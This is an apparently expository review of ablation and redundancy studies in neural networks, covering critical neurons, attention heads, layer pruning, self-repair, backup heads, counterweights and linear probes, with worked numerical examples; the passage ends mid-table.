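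The later layers were trained with this outlier present. It can affect them partly through the Norm step, which divides the whole vector by its root mean square. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so Norm shrinks each ordinary coordinate to 0.064. Without the outlier, each would stay at about 1, roughly 16 times as large. Removing one weight could therefore change every number that the next layer receives. This is probably not the full explanation. When Qin and colleagues took the Norm step out of Llama-3.2-1B one layer at a time, removing the critical neurons still caused a collapse, though the other layers kept their Norm steps. Outliers at the first token also affect how attention heads distribute attention across tokens.

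Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors, and the results fit this account of outliers. Halving the activations raised perplexity from 5.54 to 6.09, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. The later layers seem to depend more on these activations being large than on their being correct.

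An activation that hardly changes from one text to another contains little information about the text, so the collapse doesn't show that a few neurons or weights store the model's knowledge of language. It may happen mostly because later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, the same problem described above for setting activations to zero in image networks. Fixing the critical neurons at their mean activations would help separate the two explanations, but Qin and colleagues tested only multiples of the original values. They ruled out rounding errors as the cause, since the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision.

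A training experiment also suggests that super weights do not store a model's knowledge of a task. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, up to 8,192 of them, on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

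### Neurons for one kind of task

Removing critical neurons damages everything a model does. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked instead for neurons that matter for some tasks but not others. They studied the hidden neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks that covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

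Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. For example, "the key" calls for "is" and "the keys" calls for "are". The researchers scored each neuron by

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient is the change in the model's preference for the correct answer per unit of activation. A neuron that outputs 3 for "the key" and 1 for "the keys", with a gradient of 0.2, has a score of (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The score is an estimate, so they tested it directly. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative input and measured the loss of accuracy on each of the other tasks:

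| Kind of task that supplied the neurons | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their mean gave similar results. The separation is very sharp for language and weaker for physical and social reasoning, where losses within the domain are only about four times those outside it. The vocabulary that similar tasks share doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern. In GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

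These results support the distribution claim in that each task draws on many neurons, but count against it in that most of those neurons don't serve all kinds of task. The top 0.1% of hidden neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, one of the six models, is about 2,400 neurons. The top neurons for two tasks of the same kind overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Even 12.9% is modest, so the tasks in a domain don't all use one fixed block of neurons.

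The scoring method also misses some neurons that the tasks need, because it finds only those that help to distinguish one answer from another. A neuron with the same activation for both inputs scores zero, even if the model would collapse without it. The method would therefore miss most of the neurons that produce constant outliers.

### Attention heads

Experiments on attention heads began in 2019 with two well-known papers, both reviewed in Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). In one of them, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig set the output of each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early transformer, to zero. Most heads made little difference to performance on the tasks tested. The heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important, and some that looked minor were critical.

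In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave each head a switch that training could turn off, and added a penalty that favoured using fewer heads. Here too, most heads could be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance. Many of the important heads had recognisable functions, such as handling rare words. But the model kept learning while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of the removed ones, as in pruned image networks.

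Kadem and Zheng point out that the effect of removing one head often depends on which others are present, because heads can substitute for one another and later parts of the model can compensate for a loss. Testing heads one at a time misses this dependence. For BERT, testing each head alone takes 144 runs, but testing every pair takes 10,296, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test exhaustively.

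In later work, Qin and colleagues set the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in attention blocks to zero. Perplexity rose from 13.47 to 14.83 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 18.16 to 109 in the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Neither increase was close to the collapse caused by removing a few neurons in the down-projections. A head can be important for a particular behavior without being important for perplexity. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing certain heads weakened a model's safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests.

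### Removing whole layers

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a simple way to find whole layers that might be dispensable. They compared the stream entering each layer with the stream leaving it, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A layer that barely changes the stream's direction is a candidate for removal. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed up to half the layers of a model. According to Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, this did not significantly affect scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it did affect performance on mathematics.

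Perplexity suffers much more. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, removed about a quarter of the layers from several models without any retraining. They compared the ShortGPT method with their own, which sorts layers into groups with similar streams and spreads the removals over the groups. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

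| Model | Layers removed | Intact | ShortGPT | Grouped by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 9.92 | 24.25 | 18.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 6.24 | 63.42 | 27.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 9.71 | 230.98 | 22.18 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 5.75 | 161.78 | 22.86 |

Even with the better method, perplexity roughly doubled in OLMo and rose about fourfold in Llama and Mistral. Removing two more layers from Llama raised its perplexity to 155. Similarity between layers therefore helps choose which layers to remove first, but it doesn't show that any of them are useless. Yun and colleagues also found that the pattern of similarity depends on the model family. In the Qwen models, even distant layers had similar streams, while in the Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, mostly neighboring layers did.

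To find out what deeper layers do, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed, working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten primary-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later computations a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. Yet layers in the second half were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token.

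The researchers conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the current prediction. To check this, they applied the model's final output step to the stream at each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle layer, the predictions moved steadily towards the final one.

Csordás and colleagues also found little sign that models use more layers for harder problems. If a model solved a problem in steps that built on earlier results, later steps should take place in deeper layers. But the depth of the important computation did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. They describe the second half of the layers as underused, which is a claim about efficiency rather than redundancy. Layers that make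 separate improvements to a prediction are not copies of one another, so removing several of them removes the improvements they make.

### Effective depth in untrained networks

Similar streams can make a model seem to use only a few of its layers. Gahtan and colleagues put this impression into a single number, the effective depth, and then showed why it is misleading. For a model with L layers,

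effective depth = L / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) × ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the average similarity between the streams of layers that are k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If all the streams are unrelated, ρ is always 0 and the effective depth is L. If they are all the same, it is 1. For models with seven billion parameters or more and 32 to 64 layers, the researchers measured values between 1.15 and 2.30.

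The stream is a running total, so the totals at two layers resemble each other even if every layer adds something new. A result of about two therefore doesn't show that these models use only about two of their layers. Suppose all the additions are unrelated and equally large. The stream after layer 2 then makes up half of the stream after layer 4, and their similarity is 2/4. In a four-layer model, the six pairs of layers have similarities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/3, 2/4 and 3/4, which add up to 3. The formula gives 4 / (1 + 2 × 3/4) = 1.6. For L layers, the result is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 however many layers the model has.

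Gahtan and colleagues also measured untrained networks with random weights. Effective depth divided by the number of layers was 0.037 for the trained OLMo-2-7B and 0.036 for its random counterpart. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.046 and 0.035. The difference was at most 0.018 across all nine pairs. Low effective depth therefore results mostly from adding each layer's output to the residual stream, and is poor evidence that training has left layers unused.

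Most trained models fell below the theoretical value of 2L/(L + 1), typically by 20–44%, because their layers made correlated additions, so some of the redundancy may be real. The results from random networks weaken any argument for removing a layer based only on how little the stream changes. They don't undermine the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues, who also measured the effects of an intervention.

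### How the test affects which layers look redundant

A layer can also look redundant on one test and important on another. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three models with about eight billion parameters each. They chose the layers either to keep perplexity on ordinary web text as low as possible or to keep correct answers to common-sense questions more likely than wrong ones. Choosing by perplexity mostly removed a continuous run of layers from the middle to the end of the network, while choosing by answers removed layers that were more spread out.

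The two choices produced very different models. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B after the researchers removed seven layers one at a time, choosing the least harmful each time:

| Basis for choosing the layers | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on six reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 6.24 | 75.9% |
| Perplexity on web text | 13.10 | 57.1% |
| Answers to common-sense questions | 645.59 | 61.0% |

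The model with a perplexity of 646 was the more accurate of the two shortened models. Random guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so removing layers chosen by perplexity eliminated about 49% of the model's advantage over chance, and removing layers chosen by answers eliminated about 39%. Kim and colleagues compared seven search methods for choosing layers by perplexity. In five of the six cases, the methods that reached a lower perplexity tended to give slightly lower accuracy. The trend is weak, with only seven methods per case, but it does not support using perplexity as a substitute for accuracy.

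The experiment changed both the text and the goal, so it can't show which mattered more. It also used a single random seed, and the choice of search method affected accuracy about as much as the choice of test did. Still, different tests led to the removal of different layers, which suggests that redundancy is not a fixed property of a layer.

Removing a layer can damage a model's reasoning while barely changing its perplexity, because perplexity averages over all tokens and most require little reasoning. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a calculation that a certain layer performs. Removing the layer cuts the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average of −log p rises by log(9)/100, or about 0.022, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.2. Judged by perplexity, the layer seems almost useless, but without it the model gets the calculation wrong nearly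 every time.

Small losses also build up when an answer takes many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. This may help explain why, in the experiments by Gromov and colleagues, performance fell on mathematics when it did not fall on general knowledge, since a multiple-choice question about a fact often needs only one step.

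Damage can also raise perplexity sharply while reducing multiple-choice accuracy much less, because the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others. If all four options become a thousand times less likely, perplexity rises but the ranking stays the same. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

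## Removing several parts at once, and how the rest compensates

Each of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B seemed unimportant when researchers removed it alone, but removing all four ruined the model. Removing parts one at a time makes a part seem less important than it is whenever another part can take over its function.

Joint ablation, the removal of several parts at once, can reveal such cases. The usual test compares the joint damage with the sum of the damages from removing each part alone. The table works this out for two units, A and B, with damage as a percentage of the function lost:

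| How A and B do the job | Remove A | Remove B | Sum | Remove both | Both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | no finite value |
| Either can do 90% of it alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Each does half | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| It takes both | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

When the units can substitute for each other, removing both does more damage than the sum of the single removals, because each single removal leaves a substitute in place. A ratio below 1 means that the first removal has already done some of the damage that the second would have done. In the last row, A might pass its result to B. Neither unit is redundant, since removing either one is enough to cause the failure.

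A limit on the possible damage also lowers the ratio. A classifier with ten equally common classes rarely falls much below 10% accuracy, so if one removal has already cut accuracy to 15%, a second can do little further damage.

### Ratios below 1 in Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, treats ratios below 1 as a sign of redundancy. The study concerns Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to find directions associated with biological processes such as cell division. The experiment removed these features singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. For three features, the ratio was

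R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the average change in a later feature, divided by how much that feature normally varies. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same process. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as the number of removed features grows.

The table above suggests that the Geneformer features are not substitutes for one another. If they were, removing them together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, giving a ratio above 1, but only seven of 5,000 measured effects exceeded that sum. Removing the last of three substitutes should also do the most damage, but the third removal usually added very little. Each triple had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may act partly through the later ones. In a pure chain of this kind, removing one feature would do as much damage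 as removing all of them, giving ratios of 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples.

The ratio can fall below 1 even when the features don't interact. If removing A raises a later feature by 1 and removing B lowers it by 1, removing both leaves it unchanged and the ratio is 0. The only triple that mixed two processes had a ratio of 0.56, slightly below the average for the others. That is hard to explain if the ratio measures information shared within a process. The effects of the removals overlap or cancel, but this doesn't show that Geneformer's features can substitute for one another.

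### Backup heads

Self-repair is a change in other parts of a network that offsets some of the damage when one part is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it while studying how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

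They measured performance as the difference between the logits of the two names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Three heads, which they called name movers, did most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Other heads reduced the name movers' attention to "John".

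Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names, which kept the information that a name should come next but removed the information about which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which had contributed less before, then had the largest direct influence on the answer. Four of these backup heads closely resembled the name movers. The other four behaved differently, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

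In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers cut the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. This is the pattern expected of parts that substitute for each other, and the opposite of the one in Geneformer.

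A backup head that does nothing in the intact model is hard to find, because removing it alone has no effect, just like removing an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers first, then ranked every other head by how much more its removal mattered than in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads they removed first. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

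### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer or feed-forward block at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the right token's logit when only the layer's own contribution changes and every other part keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the response of later layers:

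total effect = direct effect + change in the contributions of later layers

Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". Removing it has a direct effect of −2. If later layers add 1.4 more than before, the total effect is −0.6.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect, even though the removal should also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one example, they removed attention layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

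Self-repair can arise without dropout, since it occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without it. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout. Dropout may have strengthened those heads, but their existence is weak evidence that dropout makes networks encode features redundantly.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

Both studies used a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several model families while the models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the total change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

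Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but rarely enough to restore the logit fully. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair occurred even when no head or feed-forward block came after the removed head. The cause was the last Norm step, called LayerNorm, just before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the removal, then

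change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other part now performs the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and advise treating the figure as rough. Elsewhere they give 30% as LayerNorm's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If total self-repair were 60% of the direct effect, a LayerNorm contribution of 30% of the direct effect would be half of the self-repair.

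Another part of the repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward block. This block has 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B, yet after one head was removed, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Many of these neurons had been lowering the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less once the head was gone. The neurons that compensated varied from token to token. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

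Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is complete. This would explain why GPT-2's backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, even when nobody has removed anything. The idea fits less well with their informal observation that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

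### Repair or a standing counterweight

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their account, some parts of the intact model, which they call counterweights, already oppose the part that researchers later remove. Removing that part also ends the opposition, which looks like compensation but isn't really repair.

A layer that adds 2 to a logit shows why the accounts are easy to confuse:

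| What the other part does | Logit in the intact model | Logit without the layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: adds 1.4 only when the layer is gone | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Counterweight: subtracts 70% of what the layer adds | 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.6 |

In both cases the loss is 0.6 and self-repair, as usually defined, is 1.4, but only the backup does the missing layer's job. With the counterweight, the loss is small because the layer's net effect was already small before it was removed, so a small loss is not evidence of redundancy.

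To test whether the backup heads caused the repair, Gong and colleagues froze them at their original outputs after removing the name movers. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57. The same test would not distinguish the two accounts in the table, because freezing the other part lowers the final logit by 1.4 under both. Gong and colleagues also took a more informative measurement, the backup heads' direct contribution to the right name. It rose from 0.57 before the removal to 1.68 after it, so these heads were supporting the right answer and not just opposing it less.

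Ahmad and colleagues define counterweights broadly enough to include such heads. Their definition depends on how a part's contribution changes as the signal it responds to gets weaker. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict.

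Instead of simply removing a core neuron, they set its activation to

m + λ × (a − m)

where a is its normal activation, m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement, and λ is the dose. Suppose the neuron outputs 10 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so m is 6. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 10, a dose of 0 sets it to 6, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, as if the statement were false. Fixing the neuron at zero corresponds to a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond reversing the signal. An ordinary ablation can therefore be a much stronger intervention than it seems, and its strength differs from one statement to another.

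If a backup switches on only when the core signal fails, its contribution should stay level at first and rise after some threshold. A counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, so its contribution E should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

"Own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the slope. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Slope size was also related to how closely a part's input weights matched the core neuron's output weights, which supports the idea that the connection exists before any removal.

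These results count against an abrupt switch, but they don't establish that the relationship is linear. Ahmad and colleagues report that a quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of the straight line's error. A backup that comes on gradually would also give a smooth curve. A set of abrupt switches might too, because each point averages hundreds of statements and the threshold could differ between them. Analysing closely spaced doses one statement at a time would be a sharper test.

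They also tested GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the line. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup heads. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to push against the right name, while the slopes of the five backup heads add up to only about −0.31. Much of the apparent repair in this test therefore came from that one head pushing less against the right name. However, the intervention changed only two of the three name movers, so it did not recreate the failure in which Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads.

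The evidence from GPT-2 fits a mixture of the two accounts. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads' response grew as more name movers were removed, which is more like a gradual coupling than a switch. But the backup heads also made a large positive contribution after the removal, so the network had a partial substitute for the lost name movers.

### A group of six neurons

Parts can also substitute for one another without changing their behavior if there are more of them than the task requires. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found such a group in Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated which feed-forward neurons mattered most for the next token on ten million prompts. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and divided the resulting network into groups they call communities.

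One community has six neurons in six different layers, and it promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and altered predictions,

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

where p is the probability of a token in the intact model, q is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and now gives it a probability of 1%, the divergence is 4.6.

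Removing the six neurons from the otherwise intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing almost all of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, but keeping these six and four others that are important on many kinds of prompt, gave a median of 0.053. The other neurons in those layers therefore contribute little to this prediction and can't replace the six.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with almost all the other neurons in those layers already removed. The strongest neuron is in layer 14. These are some of the average divergences:

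| Community neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone can perform most of the group's function, yet removing only that neuron makes almost no difference, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. The increases in divergence from removing each of the six neurons separately add up to well under 0.2, while removing all six at once raises it by 4.50.

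Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Part of the gap arises because divergence grows faster than the number of neurons removed. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the right one leads by 6 logits, and each of six neurons adds 2 to that lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 4 and a divergence of about 0.01. Removing all six puts the right token 6 logits behind, and the divergence is about 6. This can happen without any neuron responding to the loss of another, because the six together add more than the right token needs to stay ahead.

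This community fits the damage-tolerance claim only when it loses a single neuron. It fits the distribution claim less well, since six neurons out of 86,016 carry most of what those layers contribute to the rule. It may also be atypical, because communities of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Some communities also depend heavily on a single neuron. In one that copies names and other items from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

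## Reading information from subsets of neurons with probes

Ablation can show that a network needs a part without showing what information the part contains. To find out what information is there, researchers record a layer's activations for labelled inputs and train a linear probe on them. For each class c, the probe calculates

score(c) = w₁(c) × a₁ + … + wₙ(c) × aₙ + b(c)

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the layer's n units, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights w and constants b. For a layer of 2,048 units and ten classes, that makes 20,490 numbers. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

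An accuracy of 90% means weighted sums of the activations give the right class for 90% of new inputs. Low accuracy doesn't prove the information is missing. In the earlier synergy example, two units together determine whether the answer is "cat", but a linear probe on them can be right at most 75% of the time.

To test for redundancy, researchers train one probe on the whole layer and another on only some of its units. If both are equally accurate, a probe doesn't need the other units for that task.

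### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained probes on random subsets of the last hidden layer of image networks. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the probes had to classify images from other datasets. With a random 20% of the units in a ResNet-50, about 410 out of 2,048, a probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer. Different random draws gave almost the same result, so the information can't have been concentrated in a few units that some draws would miss. Nanda and colleagues call this pattern diffused redundancy and measure it by

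DR = 1 − f/n

where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of random units that is enough. A number is enough if

average of A(S)/A(all) ≥ δ

where A(S) is the accuracy of a probe on a random set S of that size, A(all) is the accuracy of a probe on the whole layer, and δ is the share of accuracy to be kept. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the researchers tested a few sizes and drew five sets of each. These are their results for δ = 0.9, expressed as the share of units they could drop:

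| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

A tenth of ResNet-50's units is enough for CIFAR-10, but Flowers, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, requires four-fifths of them. The researchers suggest that tasks with more classes need more units. That can't be the whole explanation, because half the units are enough for CIFAR-100, which has almost as many classes as Flowers.

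The 90% threshold is also lenient. If the full probe is right 90% of the time, a smaller one passes with 81%, which is nearly twice the error rate. As in the pruning experiments, most of the lost accuracy was in a few classes.

Wider layers tend to have higher scores, partly because the score is a fraction of the layer's width. On CIFAR-10, the five networks each needed between about 100 and 205 units, although the widest layer has more than ten times as many units as the narrowest. Nanda and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 with a narrower last hidden layer. The redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer shrank, and a version with eight units needed all eight.

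Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, had more diffused redundancy than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes. So did networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Changing the strength of dropout made almost no difference. The researchers found diffused redundancy even in a network trained to put the most useful information in its first few units. They conjecture that wide layers naturally produce it.

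### Comparing a part with the whole

Nanda and colleagues also compared subsets with the whole layer without training a probe. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of units treat the same images as similar. For each set of units, one calculates the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of images, arranges the results in a table and subtracts the row and column averages. If K and L are the two tables, then

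CKA = (K · L) / √((K · K) × (L · L))

where K · L is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The two sets of units don't need to be the same size.

If all the units in a layer were uncorrelated and varied equally, a random tenth of them would have a CKA of about 0.32 (√0.1) with the whole layer. Two random tenths would have a CKA of about 0.1 with each other, because they would share only a few units. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the measured CKA was above 0.9 between a random tenth and the whole layer, and about 0.8 between two random tenths. In the ordinary ResNet-50, two random subsets each had to contain 20% of the units for their CKA to reach about 0.8.

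The units in these layers therefore overlap heavily in what they respond to. But directions with large variation dominate the dot products, so CKA can be high even when a subset has lost a subtle distinction between two flowers. CKA was nearly the same across datasets, while the probes' accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. Nanda and colleagues consider the probes the harder test and rely mainly on them.

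### Copies or mixtures

Random subsets can work well even if no unit is a copy of another. Suppose two independent features of an image, s and t, determine the outputs of four units:

| Unit | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | s + t |
| 2 | s − t |
| 3 | 2s + t |
| 4 | s + 2t |

Any two units are enough to work out both features, so a probe needs only half the layer. Yet all four units are different, and units 1 and 2 are uncorrelated if s and t have equal variance. The layer is redundant because it has four units and only two features to represent.

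This kind of redundancy does not necessarily protect the network from damage. If the next layer calculates s as half the sum of units 1 and 2, losing unit 2 leaves it with (s + t)/2 instead of s. A new probe could calculate s by subtracting unit 1 from unit 3, but the next layer's weights are fixed. Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for every subset, so their results don't directly support the damage-tolerance claim.

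Their comparison with principal components suggests that real layers resemble this example. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to those before it. Probes on random units did worse than probes on the same number of top principal components when they used fewer than about 20% of the units, and about equally well when they used more. Probes on the components with the least variation did much worse. A signal with relatively few dimensions, spread over many units, would produce this pattern without any copying. However, probes on random units and on top components must eventually perform equally well, since both end up using the complete layer.

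The researchers also replaced the random units with random mixtures of all the units in the layer, and probes on these mixtures were significantly less accurate. In the example above, a random mixture would be just as useful as a unit, so something about real units makes them better than arbitrary directions. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with rotated axes supports this, since single units mattered more to particular classes than random directions did. Some of the gap in probe accuracy might instead come from how the probes were trained, because a learning rate that suits single units may not suit mixtures.

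### Interchangeable groups of units

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, ran a stricter test. They kept a random subset of the last hidden layer, set all its other units to zero and used the network's own output weights, with no retraining. They drew 500 random subsets of each size. Above a critical size, the subset still classified nearly every training image correctly, and its error on new images followed the rule

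error(w) − error(∞) ∝ 1/√w

where w is the number of units kept and error(∞) is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Keeping four times as many units therefore halves the excess error. Complete networks of different widths followed roughly the same rule, so a large random part of a wide network performed about as well as a whole network of that size.

The average of w independent measurements also becomes more accurate in proportion to √w. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the units provide repeated measurements of the same features, each with its own noise. To check this, they used a linear formula to predict the whole layer's activations from a subset of its units. When the subset was larger than the critical size, the prediction was almost perfect, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units.

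| Task | Units in the layer | Critical size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
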